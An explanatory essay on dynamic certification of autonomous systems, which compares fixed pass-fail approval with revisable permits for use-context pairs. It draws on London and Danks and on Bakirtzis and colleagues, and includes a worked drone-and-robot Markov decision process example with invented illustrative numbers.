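# Dynamic certification of autonomous systems as an alternative to pass-fail testing before deployment

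## What certification does, and what a use-context pair is

Certification is the formal decision that people may use a system. Either a regulator makes that decision or a manufacturer makes it under the regulator's rules. Aircraft, cars and medicines all go through some form of certification. Governments are now working out which form suits machines that act with little or no human control, such as delivery drones, pavement robots and driverless cars.

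Static certification, the familiar approach, is a fixed test that a system passes or fails once, before deployment, against criteria set in advance. Dynamic certification is a proposed alternative in which a regulator approves a system for particular tasks in particular conditions, then adds or removes approvals as evidence comes in. *Dynamic Certification for Autonomous Systems* (Bakirtzis, Carr and colleagues, 2022) defines it as "the iterative revision of permissible (use, context) pairs for a system".

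### Who decides, and when

A public authority decides whether to approve a new aircraft design before any customer can fly the aircraft. In the United States, an applicant submits the design of an aircraft, engine or propeller to the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which may issue a type certificate at the end of its five-phase *Original Design Approval Process*. The certificate covers the design, or type, and provides a basis for approving each aircraft built to it. A maker who wants to change the design later has to repeat at least part of the process. If a dangerous defect appears in service, the authority can order repairs or new limits, and an operator who ignores the order is not allowed to fly the aircraft.

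This arrangement is generally called type approval. An authority examines a design and approves it before sale. The European Union uses it for cars as well. According to the Council of the EU, Regulation 2018/858 sets the requirements for type approval of all new vehicles and their systems and components.

In the United States, by contrast, manufacturers certify their own vehicles, and no official approves a new car model as safe. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) explains this procedure, known as self-certification, in a handbook for newcomers to the industry, *Requirements for Manufacturers of Motor Vehicles and Motor Vehicle Equipment* (2026). The agency writes safety standards, which by law must use objective terms, and each standard sets a minimum level of performance. The manufacturer must take "reasonable care" when it declares that its vehicles comply, and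 it risks civil penalties if it breaks the rules. According to a separate NHTSA notice, the test procedures in the standards apply to the agency's own compliance checks.

Those checks come after the car is on the market. The American Automotive Policy Council, which lobbies for US carmakers, notes that the agency can test any new vehicle from any dealer's lot. The council calls the American system "trust-but verify" and type approval the reverse. It also reports that many carmakers find the American system stricter, though it has an interest in saying so.

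Type approval and self-certification differ in who makes the decision, which is separate from whether the decision is fixed or dynamic. A European authority and an American carmaker can both use preset criteria and decide once, before sale. A regulator could also, in principle, let companies certify themselves for a few uses at first and more later.

Medicines come closer to that last pattern, with a regulator making the decisions. According to Bakirtzis and colleagues, the US Food and Drug Administration first approves a drug for limited uses under careful oversight, then gradually broadens the approval as monitoring and further studies show that the drug is safe and works. The philosophers London and Danks, in *Regulating Autonomous Vehicles*, a proposal for a 2018 conference, add that approval is for particular medical conditions and that follow-up typically runs for many years. Both papers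 take drug approval as their model for autonomous machines, but Danks is an author of both, so their agreement is not independent evidence of the model's merits.

### What makes a system autonomous

It is easy to write a standard for brakes because the tester knows the speed, the load and the road surface, and can measure how far the car travels before it stops. London and Danks argue that every such standard assumes a well-defined context of operation, and that in ordinary cars the other components or the driver supply that context.

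Simple cruise control holds a fixed speed, and the driver has to keep checking that the speed suits the road and traffic. More advanced cruise control adjusts the speed automatically, but the driver still decides where to use it. An autonomous vehicle has to make that decision too. It must identify its situation and select the behaviour that serves its goal there while following the rules.

Autonomy in this sense means more than operating without human control. A lift runs without an operator, but the building fixes its context, which consists of a shaft, some doors and a list of floors. A robot on a public pavement may meet a street market, a burst water main or a child who wants to ride on it, and it has to recognise each of these before it can respond correctly.

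London and Danks conclude that the usual kind of standard requires a list of contexts in advance, which nobody can provide for autonomous systems. They doubt that a standard for recognising contexts is possible. Their argument does not fully support this doubt, because a test that cannot cover every context might still cover enough of them. They also say that the difficulties need not be insurmountable.

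Their comparison with human drivers is harder to dismiss. A driving examiner watches a candidate briefly on a simple course, then licenses that person for roads neither of them has seen. The examiner can do this by assuming that a person who knows the rules and handles the course has the other abilities driving requires. That assumption is not yet justified for a machine, which might pass the course perfectly and then mistake a reflection in a shop window for an open path.

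### One robot, many pairs

Suppose a company builds a knee-high, wheeled delivery robot that carries parcels along pavements at walking pace and stops if it loses its radio link.

A delivery robot's use is the task that someone gives it, such as carrying parcels of up to ten kilograms from a depot to front doors. Its context is the conditions in which it does the task, such as suburban pavements in dry weather and daylight, with few people about and a good signal. Together, these make one use-context pair. If the company sends the same robot with the same parcels into a city centre at rush hour, the context changes, so the pair is a new one. The pair is also new if the robot stays in the suburb but carries hot soup, or blood samples that spoil after an hour, because its use has changed.

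Dynamic certification approves use-context pairs because the danger seldom comes from the machine alone. London and Danks imagine a delivery truck that travels only between a freight terminal and a handful of depots on controlled roads, and then an identical truck, running the same code, that must reach any address in a city. They hold that regulators should assess the truck again for the second job, because it involves more kinds of situation and more variation within each kind. A type certificate for the truck's design would not reflect that change unless it also limited where the truck may go.

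Contexts can be defined broadly or narrowly, and both choices cause problems. "Suburban pavements" includes steep streets, school gates at half past three and pavements under wet leaves, so a permit for suburban pavements may cover conditions in which nobody has watched the robot work. Splitting this context into forty narrower ones solves that problem but leaves the company with only a little evidence about each.

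Engineers of automated vehicles call the conditions in the pair the operational design domain. BSI's *Operational design domain (ODD)* (2023), a glossary entry from the British standards body, follows the engineering standard SAE J3016 in defining it as the operating conditions under which a driving system "is specifically designed to function". These can include weather, geography, time of day, and the presence or absence of certain traffic and road features. Standardland's *ODD*, another glossary entry, gives the example of a driverless vehicle that works only within a mapped area, in daylight, at no more than 25 miles an hour. For the delivery robot, the domain might be the pavements of three named suburbs between eight in the morning and dusk, when there is no snow or ice.

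The company defines a robot's operational design domain when it designs the robot. The regulator decides the permitted context, which may be narrower than that domain. The domain also doesn't determine what the robot may be used for, since it covers the same three suburbs whether the robot carries books or blood.

Stating a domain also requires the robot to recognise when it has left that domain and respond safely. Under guidance from the University of York, a developer must show that the vehicle is safe within the defined conditions, that it detects when those conditions no longer hold, and that it then reaches a safe state, either by handing over to a person or by bringing itself to a condition of minimum risk. If fog rolls in, the delivery robot has to detect it and then stop somewhere that leaves room for a wheelchair. A boundary on a permit reduces the problem of recognising contexts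 to repeatedly judging whether the robot is still inside the boundary. A robot that often misjudges this is unsafe, even if it drives well in clear weather.

If the company cannot provide enough evidence, the York guidance suggests tighter restrictions. This is a step towards thinking in terms of permitted use-context pairs, although a company could narrow its domain during design and never revisit it.

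To persuade the regulator, the company needs an argument as well as test results, and it can present both in a safety case. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Safety Case and Safety Case Report* (2024) quotes a British defence standard that defines a safety case as "a structured argument, supported by a body of evidence", that a system is safe for a given application in a given environment. The application and the environment correspond closely to the use and the context. For the robot, the top claim might be that it delivers parcels on dry suburban pavements by daylight with acceptably low risk to passers-by. The supporting claims would be that the robot sees people early enough to stop, that its brakes hold on the steepest street in the area, and that a lost signal never leaves it standing in a road. Each supporting claim needs evidence, such as brake measurements, records of supervised runs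 and an analysis of what happened each time an attendant had to step in.

A safety case is an argument that a system is safe, and certification is the decision someone makes after reading it. A company can write the safety case for a single decision before launch, or rewrite it each time it asks to have another use-context pair certified.

### The same robot under a fixed test and under a list

Under a fixed test, the regulator might require the robot to stop within half a metre from walking pace, detect a child-sized dummy in fifty trials out of fifty, climb a kerb ramp, and halt within two seconds of losing its signal. The robot gets its certificate if it does all this, but fails if it misses the dummy even once. The target is known in advance and is the same for every company. But a city official who reads the certificate learns only that the robot passed. She can't learn whether it copes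 with snow, or with a crowd leaving a football ground, unless the test covered those conditions.

Under dynamic certification, she would read a list instead. The entries below are invented, and all are for the same use, which is delivering parcels of up to ten kilograms from a depot to a front door.

| Context | Permission in March | Permission in September |
|---|---|---|
| Suburban pavements, dry, daylight | Yes | Yes |
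| Suburban pavements, dry, after dark | Only with an attendant | Yes |
| Suburban pavements, heavy rain | Yes | No, after several robots slid off kerbs |
| City-centre pavements, dry, daylight | No | Only with an attendant |

Two of the entries grew between March and September and one shrank. Each change requires evidence and an official who acts on it. Bakirtzis and colleagues would gather the evidence in three stages of testing, from the laboratory to monitored daily operation. The rain entry is the most demanding in the table, because somebody had to take away a permission the company already had.

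Both pass-fail testing and dynamic certification can limit how a system is used, but only dynamic certification involves revising those limits. The March column on its own would not be dynamic certification, because a regulator could draw up the same list after a fixed test and leave it unchanged for ten years.

Current rules for road vehicles mix the two. According to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026), a United Nations forum approved the first global regulations for fully automated driving in June 2026. Manufacturers must show before approval that the system poses no unreasonable risk and drives at least as well as a competent human, and they must keep monitoring and reporting its performance afterwards. Session reports in UNECE's *Automated Driving Systems* (2026) record the Japanese co-chair of the drafting group explaining that the drafts rely more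 on the safety case and in-service monitoring than on strict pass/fail criteria. Such monitoring yields the evidence a regulator would need to revise permissions, but it becomes dynamic certification only when an authority uses that evidence to change what the vehicle may do.

The United Nations received the draft regulation on vehicle approvals on 28 July and allows six months for objections before the draft counts as adopted, according to its treaty notice (United Nations, 2026). UN News's estimate that the rules would take effect within about a month was therefore too early for this regulation. Machines like the delivery robot may have to wait longer, since UNECE's *Regulatory fitness for Automated Driving Systems* (2026) concludes that delivery robots might need consideration as a vehicle category in future.

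### Three positions

Supporters of guarantees before deployment think a company should prove its system safe against demanding criteria, set in advance, before using it on public pavements. Supporters of dynamic certification would let the robot start early on a short list of low-risk use-context pairs and make every further permission depend on how it performs there. Supporters of releasing first would require no prior approval and would rely on monitoring, recalls and lawsuits to correct problems.

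Much of the disagreement is about facts. People disagree about how much anyone can know about such a machine before it meets the public, and whether regulators really withdraw a permission once a company has built a business on it. They also disagree about whether a robot's good year in one suburb is evidence of how it will do in the city centre, or after the company replaces its software. Other parts of the dispute concern fairness, because all three approaches leave something to learn in public, and a pedestrian who is there when the robot makes a mistake never agreed to take part. The robot has a single job, so its use-context pairs are fairly easy to write down, but a general-purpose AI agent takes on whatever task its user types in, and it is uncertain whether anyone could list its pairs.

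## The case for dynamic certification

In 2016 the US Department of Transportation suggested regulating driverless cars much as it regulates brakes. It would research new measures of performance, set thresholds for them, design test procedures, and write all of this into its vehicle safety standards. David Danks and Alex John London, philosophers then at Carnegie Mellon University, thought this approach did not suit autonomous vehicles, and their reply began the case for dynamic certification.

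London and Danks first replied in a 2017 opinion article in *IEEE Intelligent Systems*. *AI Ethics Experts Propose Driverless Car Regulations Similar To Drug Approval Process*, Rea's account for the university, describes their proposal as a phased process modelled on drug approval. A driverless car would begin in simulated landscapes and climates, then move to a few real settings with trained human "co-pilots". After that it would run under monitored permits, whose restrictions would ease as it met its goals. They made the fuller argument in their conference paper a year later.

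### The missing precondition

Every performance standard assumes a known context, but an autonomous vehicle has to recognise its context for itself. London and Danks conclude that regulators therefore lack the known context they need to write a standard for these vehicles. The department's new tests might be far more sophisticated than a braking test, but they would still use a fixed context, a tolerance and a pass-or-fail verdict.

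London and Danks then list seven uncertainties about how such a vehicle recognises its context and acts on it. Each appears here with an invented example for the pavement delivery robot.

1. Do the contexts form a closed list or an open one? The robot's designers may have planned for forty kinds of pavement and have no way of telling whether there is a forty-first.
2. Can the vehicle recognise each context from its features, and how reliably? Children, parked cars and an adult in a bright jacket suggest a school gate, but they could also be a street party.
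3. How sensitive are those features to ordinary changes in the same place? Once people learn that the robot always gives way, some of them will walk straight at it.
4. Do the features mean the same thing elsewhere? Uniforms pick out schoolchildren in one city and not in another.
5. Can the sensors detect the features in all conditions? Low winter sun may blind a camera.
6. When the vehicle has the context right, does it behave as the rules there require? The robot may know that it is at a crossing and still edge forward.
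7. When it has the context wrong, how quickly and safely does it recover?

London and Danks hold that a traditional standard presupposes good answers to all seven uncertainties. That seems too strong for the last three, because an ordinary test can measure them, at least in the contexts the tester thinks of. An examiner can shine a lamp into the camera, or deliberately fool the robot and time its recovery. The argument depends mostly on the first uncertainty, because if the list of contexts is open-ended, a tester cannot say what share of it the tests have covered.

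### Which fixed tests the argument rules out

London and Danks write that current vehicle regulation cannot give credible assurance of safety "to the extent that" autonomous vehicles work outside clear, well-defined contexts. Their argument therefore has little bearing on a shuttle that runs along one fenced lane, since someone can probably list what might happen there.

If the list of contexts really is open, a regulator cannot test them one by one, but it could still test a sample. It could send the robot out under supervision for thousands of hours, on streets and at times drawn at random from its future work, and grant a certificate if the injury rate fell below a limit fixed in advance. The regulator would not need to list the contexts, because street markets and burst water mains will occur in a large enough sample about as often as they do in life. The human driving test is also a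 fixed test of someone who must recognise contexts unaided, though it relies on what examiners can assume about people.

London and Danks accept thresholds of this kind. They suggest that their regulator might begin with population-level benchmarks, such as a number of driving hours without human intervention or a tolerable accident rate, and approve the vehicle only for the contexts in which it met them. Their scheme therefore still uses criteria set in advance. Their first argument counts only against standards that require a complete list of contexts, and only where nobody can write one.

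Sampling has its own weaknesses, however, because an average can hide a dangerous context. If the robot spends one per cent of its hours at school gates and is twenty times as dangerous there as elsewhere, its overall accident rate is only 19 per cent higher than if school gates were as safe as everywhere else, so it might well pass. London and Danks similarly find claims such as two million miles without an accident relatively uninformative unless the company also reports where the vehicle drove.

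A sample also describes only the streets, season and software it came from. If pedestrians change their habits, the result goes out of date, and a regulator who repeats the test and adjusts the permit each time has begun to practise dynamic certification. Collecting the sample means running the robot among the public before it has a certificate. A simulator could replace the street, but only for the surprises its designers thought to include. Much of the evidence for any test, fixed or not, therefore has to come from real streets, which is the better reason to start small and widen later.

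### What the regulator would approve

London and Danks say a regulator should assess an "ensemble" made up of the hardware, the software, and the assumptions about where and how people will use them. Those assumptions cover the environments in which the vehicle must recognise its context, how much variation it must handle there, and which behaviour is right in each context.

This is why London and Danks count a delivery truck on fixed routes and an identical truck on city streets as two ensembles. Even expecting the first truck to stay on its few routes may prove too optimistic, since a road closure can force a detour. They say the developer may then have to build a truck that can navigate to the depot by any route, or accept a narrower permit.

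An ensemble is safe only if people keep the vehicle within its limits, the assumptions match the real demands of the road, and the machine performs as it should. Because the first two conditions aren't about the machine, a company can make a vehicle safer without modifying its code, by changing where it goes. London and Danks note that makers of ordinary cars don't have this option. However, a regulator must reassess the ensemble whenever any part of it changes, whether that is a new district or a new sensor.

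A brake regulator needs to know only whether a car passes the test, but a regulator of ensembles needs much more information. London and Danks propose an agency like the US Food and Drug Administration to gather it. The agency could keep a vehicle off the market until it met benchmarks for safety and reliability, monitor its performance after approval, and order changes to it. It could also compel a company to disclose all its data on an ensemble, from every stage of design, development and testing, while protecting trade secrets. London and Danks expect the agency to learn which situations are hard and to pass that knowledge to the industry, perhaps as shared simulations. Rival companies would be unlikely to share such knowledge with one another.

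They do not include withdrawing an approval among the powers they formally list. They do say, in response to the objection that pedestrians never consented to take part, that the agency could halt a real-world "experiment" that was going badly. But they describe in detail only how permissions grow, and in their closing summary they refer to gradually increasing the approved contexts.

London and Danks acknowledge that the agency would intrude on companies more than current vehicle regulators do and would probably slow some development. They think this is worthwhile because buyers can't judge such vehicles for themselves and failures injure people. They add that careful developers would benefit too, since accidents involving a cheap and unreliable product could turn the public against the whole market. They largely set aside whether any government would create the agency. Its benefits would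 be spread thinly over many people, while its burdens would fall on a few developers, who would have good reason to resist its creation or, once it existed, to try to capture it.

### A model that engineers can revise

The 2018 paper identifies what a regulator should examine but gives engineers few tools for describing it. Danks worked on this problem with three engineers at the University of Texas at Austin, Georgios Bakirtzis, Steven Carr and Ufuk Topcu, in the 2022 paper that defined dynamic certification. *Communications of the ACM* published it in 2023. Bakirtzis and colleagues ask the designer to begin with a base model, a four-part description of the system. The examples in the table are again invented.

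| Part | What it describes | For the delivery robot |
|---|---|---|
| Modules | The pieces of software, and sometimes hardware, and what each one does | Software that finds people in camera images; a planner that chooses the path |
| Contexts | The conditions in which the system should succeed | Dry suburban pavements in daylight |
| Mappings | Which behaviour counts as success in each context | At a school gate, stop and wait |
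| Variations | The changes in its surroundings that the system should withstand | Wet leaves, prams, a bin in the way |

These parts correspond closely to the ensemble, and both come from an account of drug development by London and a colleague. Unlike with the ensemble, the designer can describe each part tentatively at first and revise it at any stage. If a quantity is not yet known, such as how often a machine will lose its radio signal, engineers can include it as an unknown in a mathematical model and narrow it down through testing. Bakirtzis and colleagues do this for a delivery drone that must avoid landing on a ground robot.

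The mappings are probably the hardest part to write, because they require someone to say what good behaviour is. *Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems* (Wongpiromsarn, Ghasemi and colleagues, 2023), a survey that Topcu co-wrote, gives an example from Singapore. One official driving handbook suggests leaving a metre of space when passing a parked vehicle, and another forbids drivers to cross a solid double white line. If someone has parked badly on a narrow road with such a line, a driverless car cannot follow both. Until somebody decides which rule takes priority, no test can show whether the car behaved correctly on that road.

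This is one reason Bakirtzis and colleagues want certification to cover design as well as deployment. Design decisions settle how a system is built and what it tries to achieve, including the measure of success that its software optimises. Deployment decisions settle where and for what purposes people may use it, and may mark some situations as "do not use" or as needing closer oversight. Static certification, they say, often takes the design as given and covers only deployment. They want certifiers to examine the design early, when changes cost least and engineers may not yet have written any code.

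That could prevent expensive mistakes. But officials would also work closely with the company's engineers, and an official who has helped shape a robot may find it awkward to reject it later. London and Danks already worried about regulatory capture with an agency that worked less closely with companies.

### Three stages of testing

The three stages come from London and Danks. Bakirtzis and colleagues give each of them two aims.

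Early-phase testing takes place in the laboratory or another highly controlled setting. Its first aim is to check that the modules produce the intended behaviour together. Modules that work separately can fail when combined, as Wongpiromsarn and colleagues show with a driverless car that has to make a tight turn into traffic beside a concrete barrier. The planner plots a sharp turn, but the steering controller limits how fast the wheels can turn at low speed, to protect the steering system, so the car swings wide towards the barrier. The safety system then brakes. The steering limit is even stricter at the lower speed, and the car can get stuck at the corner, stuttering in the middle of an intersection. Each module worked as intended, and an analysis traced the problem to an unlucky choice of settings.

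The second aim of early-phase testing is to develop models of the system for offline testing. Bakirtzis and colleagues consider this much less common than checking modules, because the team has to think carefully about the contexts and variations the system might plausibly encounter. London and Danks want those models to predict which changes in the surroundings are likely to worsen performance.

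Transitional testing moves the machine into the real world under close control, for instance on an industrial estate with little public traffic. Testers try to find the contexts in which it fails and learn how much its surroundings vary. To provoke failures in the delivery robot, they might hire actors to crowd it, park vans across the pavement, and send it out at dusk in drizzle. London and Danks would start in ideal conditions and add complexity, noise and novelty step by step. The stage ends when the developer believes that the machine can work independently in its intended setting and the regulator agrees. London and Danks admit that this judgement will sometimes be tricky, but say that agencies already set such thresholds through deliberation and public comment.

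In confirmatory testing, the machine does its real job within its permitted use-context pairs. People monitor it closely but impose no controls beyond the permit. The aims are to measure its reliability and to find cases in which it works exactly as built but its users still object. A delivery robot might always take the shortest legal path and so brush past people at a bus stop, because its designers counted speed as success and the people waiting do not. Bakirtzis and colleagues call this a wrong mapping, and they expect that such mismatches will often appear only when untrained people start using the machine. London and Danks propose that trained engineers supervise at first and investigate every intervention. Monitoring can ease off as the evidence builds up.

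The machine can move between the stages in any direction. If robots slide off kerbs in heavy rain during confirmatory testing, the company might go back to model wet kerbs in the laboratory, fit different wheels, and run new trials on a closed course. Meanwhile, the regulator might remove heavy rain from the conditions the permit covers. Wongpiromsarn and colleagues describe the process as one that "terminates yet starts again". They add that such certification can hold only for particular environments, not for every possible deployment.

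To keep repeated testing manageable, they would test only what had changed and then check that the change had not broken earlier guarantees. Their tight-turn example shows that this is difficult. They warn elsewhere in the survey that changing one component may affect others in unexpected ways, and a tester who can't predict those effects doesn't know which earlier tests to repeat.

### What its authors count as new

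Bakirtzis and colleagues agree that static certification, such as that used for aircraft, already has stages and feedback loops. They consider the exploratory testing and partial specification in dynamic certification new, and both run through every stage.

A confirmatory test checks whether a system performs as expected, while an exploratory test is meant to find where it stops doing so. Fifty trials with a child-sized dummy in good light would confirm that the delivery robot can detect children. An exploratory tester would change the dummy's height, clothing and distance, and dim the lights, until the robot missed it. An official could use the resulting boundary to write a permit. With partial specification, the work can start before anyone has a complete description of the system or the places it will go.

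This claim is narrower than the contrast with a one-off test suggests, and more useful, because critics can use it to see what a scheme is missing. If regulators reviewed permits every year but only counted accidents on approved streets, they would leave out the exploratory half of the proposal and learn little about streets not yet approved.

Exploratory testing also creates an incentive problem. Testers succeed by finding failures, but each failure gives the regulator a reason to refuse or narrow a permit. Bakirtzis and colleagues observe that even a harmless collision in early testing might delay approval, which they treat as a reason to look for the robot's faults in a model first. A company could instead avoid hard tests whose results it would have to disclose. Under London and Danks's scheme, the agency sees data from every stage, which makes concealment harder but gives companies no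 reason to look for failures. A regulator could run some of the hard tests itself, and London and Danks do envisage tests designed by the agency.

Bakirtzis and colleagues sometimes promise too much. They write that once testing and modelling agree, dynamic certification has ensured that the system will behave acceptably and safely. But this agreement is evidence that the model is right about the conditions already tested, and because the list of contexts is open-ended, there are always others. They are more careful in a footnote, where they concede that guarantees may rest on mistaken assumptions and that no certification process can be perfect, and claim only that continued testing helps to expose a wrong model.

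### Taking permissions away, and what is still missing

In the book chapter *Navigating the sociotechnical labyrinth*, Bakirtzis, Aler Tubella and colleagues (2024), including Danks and Topcu, say that overseers should be able to restrict or revoke permissions if a system's performance gets worse or new risks emerge. London and Danks had left this power off their list six years earlier. Bakirtzis and colleagues also explain how, after approving a narrow pair of use and context, overseers would gather information about "nearby" uses and contexts and extend the approval if the evidence supports it. A drone might start in rural areas by day, and then get permission for night flights or for more densely populated areas.

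Dynamic certification needs rules for both expanding and restricting what a system may do. The chapter calls for clear thresholds for each but sets none. There is also no agreed measure of how close two contexts are. For a drone that steers by camera, flying over the same fields at night could be a larger step than flying over a town by day, even though it may seem smaller.

The most valuable part of the chapter is its list of things that dynamic certification requires and nobody can yet do well enough. Regulators and engineers would need to measure the uncertainty that an AI system introduces, know what their models, simulations and tests mean at each step, represent the relevant features of a context, and tell whether a system puts the right values into practice. Bakirtzis and colleagues warn that without these abilities, dynamic certification could become "a mere regulatory checklist",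 no better than the deploy-and-monitor rules they reject. They also concede that regulation may at first fail to prevent catastrophic losses, and that they assume regulators can recognise good behaviour and enforce it.

London and Danks gave good reasons to doubt that a list of fixed, context-by-context tests could cover an open world. But dynamic certification requires predictions about untried contexts, which are also difficult to make in an open world. It has an advantage over a fixed test only if a cautious first permit keeps mistakes small while people learn, and what they learn helps them judge the next permit.

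A new research project aims to address some of the gaps. *Rethinking Safety Certification for Autonomous Systems* (Levy, 2026) announced it for the University of Texas at Austin in February. Researchers from Texas, Columbia, Iowa State, Stanford, Tufts and Virginia will work on the foundations of dynamic certification, which they also call lifelong certification. The Oden Institute, a research institute at Texas, describes the project as a Department of Defense project led by Topcu. The Center for Autonomy, which Topcu directs, says the Office of Naval Research supports its research on dynamic certification.

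The project has three lines of work. The first is to develop ways to record what designers, operators and users each expect of a safe system, and to track how those expectations change. The second is to find verification methods that work alongside components that learn, so that a system can adapt and still keep a measurable margin of safety. The third is to study how safety guarantees weaken outside tested conditions. This bears most directly on the concerns raised in the 2024 chapter, because a regulator who knew how quickly a guarantee weakens could judge how far a permit might safely extend beyond those conditions.

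Levy's announcement sets out plans but reports no findings. Fridovich-Keil, an engineering researcher, told The Daily Texan that "dynamic certification is hard" and that "there's a reason it's not solved yet" (*engineering researchers explore new safety systems for autonomous vehicles*, 2026). He said the project's ideal result would be to discover the limits of safety systems that adapt over time.

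The researchers will test their ideas on shipboard firefighting and underwater mine clearance, where conditions change quickly and failures are severe. These differ from civilian settings such as a suburban pavement, because a navy can withdraw its own robot without a dispute over a company's revenue, and few bystanders are present. Levy says the work does not presuppose any particular regulatory framework, and the fields of expertise he lists do not include law or public policy. The project could therefore improve the predictions a regulator relies on and still leave open whether a civilian agency would act on them.

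## A worked example: a delivery drone and a ground robot

Bakirtzis and colleagues use a small example to show how a list of permitted uses and contexts could be derived. A drone and a ground robot deliver parcels in the same streets. The drone may fly only while it has a wireless connection, and if it loses the connection, it must land where it is. A crash means that the grounded drone and the robot are in the same place. The designer wants a strategy that keeps crashes rare, and wants to know in which streets even the best strategy can't keep them rare enough.

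The example is heavily simplified. The street map is a grid of intersections, and the drone's low-level controls always get it safely from one intersection to the next. The robot moves at random, because the drone's designer may have no control over how it behaves.

### The model and the requirement

The model is a Markov decision process, which describes a series of decisions whose outcomes depend partly on chance. Each state specifies where the drone and the robot are, and whether the drone is connected or grounded. In each state the drone has a few possible actions, such as flying north or waiting. Each action can lead to several next states, with probabilities that depend only on the current state and the action, not on how the drone got there. A strategy is a rule that picks an action for every state.

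An ordinary Markov decision process needs a number for every probability. In a parametric Markov decision process, engineers can use a parameter, written as a letter, where they don't have a number. In the model by Bakirtzis and colleagues, at each step a flying drone loses its connection with probability p1 and a grounded drone regains it with probability p2. Once the parameters have values, say p1 = 0.1 and p2 = 0.5, the model becomes an ordinary one that a computer can solve. Parameters can also stand for design choices, such as how many errors a camera system may make, or for features of the context, such as poor visibility.

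The designer then must define success. Bakirtzis and colleagues write it as ¬Crash U Goal, which means "no crash until the goal", in temporal logic, a notation for statements about the order of events. Under Wongpiromsarn and colleagues' definition of "until", the goal must hold at some step, and "no crash" must hold at every step before it. A drone therefore fails if it hits the robot on the way or never arrives.

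Writing the requirement this way also helps reveal three gaps that an official who read only the English sentence could easily miss. The requirement has no deadline, so a drone that takes a week to deliver still succeeds. It stops applying at delivery, so it doesn't cover the flight home. Read strictly, it also allows a crash at the moment of arrival, unless the designer defines the goal to exclude one.

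Bakirtzis and colleagues solve the model with Storm, an open-source program for checking such models. A model checker takes a model and a property and determines that the property holds, determines that it fails, or runs out of computing resources (Hensel, Junges and colleagues, 2020, *The Probabilistic Model Checker Storm*). A typical property is that the chance of reaching an unsafe state is below 0.1. Storm can also calculate the chance itself. When a model includes choices, the user can ask whether a property holds for every possible strategy or for at least one.

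For the drone, Storm finds the strategy with the highest chance of meeting the requirement at given values of p1 and p2, and calculates that chance. The results below therefore show the best the drone can do within the model.

### From 93% to a limit on lost connections

The designer might start by assuming that p1 and p2 are equal, because both depend on signal strength. That leaves one unknown. Bakirtzis and colleagues report that, under this assumption, the drone completes its mission at least about 93% of the time.

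The assumption that p1 equals p2 is odd. A strong signal should make p1 small and p2 large, since the drone would rarely lose its connection and would quickly regain it. If the two are equal, the drone regains its connection quickly wherever it loses it often. This leaves out the worst streets, where the drone often comes down and stays down.

Bakirtzis and colleagues then suppose that real-world tests show that the two probabilities differ. The designer returns to the model, treats p1 and p2 as separate unknowns, and calculates the chance of success for each combination. The 93% figure covered only cases where the two were equal, so it no longer serves as a general minimum.

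The new results can also suggest a limit for safe use. The paper's example requires p1 to lie between 0 and 0.15. The current drone might meet that limit in the suburbs but exceed it in the city. The company could then fit a better radio to the drone or provide more signal towers. With a limit like this, an official can replace a vague word such as "suburban" with a quantity measurable street by street.

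A much simpler calculation shows how such a limit arises. It is an illustration with invented numbers, and the drone in it has no choice of route. Suppose a delivery takes ten steps and a forced landing has a 5% chance of hitting the robot. The risk at each step is then 0.05 × p1, and the chance of finishing without a crash is

success = (1 − 0.05 × p1)¹⁰.

At p1 = 0.15 this comes to 92.7%, and at p1 = 0.4 it falls to 81.7%. A regulator who required at least 92% would have to cap p1 at about 0.166. The result at 0.15 is close to the 93% that Bakirtzis and colleagues report only because of the numbers chosen here, so it does not confirm their figure.

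This formula ignores p2, as if the drone always took off again after one step. Suppose instead that the drone has a 5% chance of a collision in each step on the ground and, if it avoids one, regains its connection with probability p2. The chance that a forced landing ends in a collision then rises from 0.05 to 0.05 / (1 − 0.95 × (1 − p2)). The table shows the chance of completing ten steps in the air.

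| p1 | p2 = 1 | p2 = 0.5 | p2 = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 97.5% | 95.3% | 84.0% |
| 0.15 | 92.7% | 86.6% | 58.8% |
| 0.4 | 81.7% | 67.8% | 22.7% |

In this version, limiting p1 alone is not enough if the drone is slow to reconnect. A drone that just meets the limit of 0.15 completes fewer than six deliveries in ten when p2 is 0.1. The table also shows that assuming p1 and p2 are equal can hide much of the risk. When they are equal, the success rate in this toy model never falls below 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%, however often the connection fails, but when they differ it can fall to 23%. The drone in the paper can steer away from the robot, so its figures would be different, but its designer has the same reason to limit p2 as well.

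Bakirtzis and colleagues also consider a city with roofs on which the drone can land safely, and for this layout they can compute a strategy that succeeds whatever the values of p1 and p2. The drone crosses from one roof to another only when it can do so without a collision, and otherwise waits. For this one hazard, the city may therefore be the easier context, although it looked like the harder one, and a regulator would not need to measure the connection there. However, the crossings have to be safe even if the connection fails halfway, which depends on how the roofs are arranged and isn't true of cities in general.

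The drone may also wait a very long time for the robot to leave the area around the goal. The requirement has no deadline, so this counts as success in the model. Bakirtzis and colleagues suggest adding battery charge to the model and acknowledge that this could change which contexts are acceptable.

### When conditions change from day to day

So far p1 and p2 have been fixed but unknown numbers. In practice they may vary, for instance with the weather. A designer could ask on what share of days the drone can meet its requirement. This may be more useful than demanding a strategy that works in all weather, which would let a single rare storm rule the drone out.

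*Scenario-Based Verification of Uncertain MDPs* (Cubuktepe, Jansen and colleagues, 2019) presents a way to answer this from a sample of days. *Scenario-Based Verification of Uncertain Parametric MDPs* (Badings, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2021) corrects a technical error in that method and simplifies it. Topcu, one of the proponents of dynamic certification, worked on both papers.

The engineer draws a day at random and sets the parameters to that day's values. A model checker such as Storm then checks whether any strategy would meet the requirement on that day. The engineer repeats this many times and counts the failures. The engineer doesn't need to know the distribution of the weather, as long as the sampled days are independent draws from it.

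The count supports a conclusion such as, with 99% confidence, the drone can meet its requirement on at least 91% of days. The 91% reflects how often the weather is good enough. The confidence is below 100% because the sampled days could be unusually mild and make the drone look better than it is. To find the lower bound, Badings and colleagues calculate the probability of seeing so few failures if the true share of good days were t, and choose the t that makes this probability equal to (1 − β)/N, where β is the confidence and N is the number of days sampled.

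If the requirement was set in advance and every sampled day passes, the equation reduces to tᴺ = (1 − β)/N. For 100 days and 99% confidence, t is the hundredth root of 0.0001, or about 91.2%. If 20 of the 100 days fail, the bound drops to 62.2%, well below the 80% observed, though sampling more days would narrow the gap.

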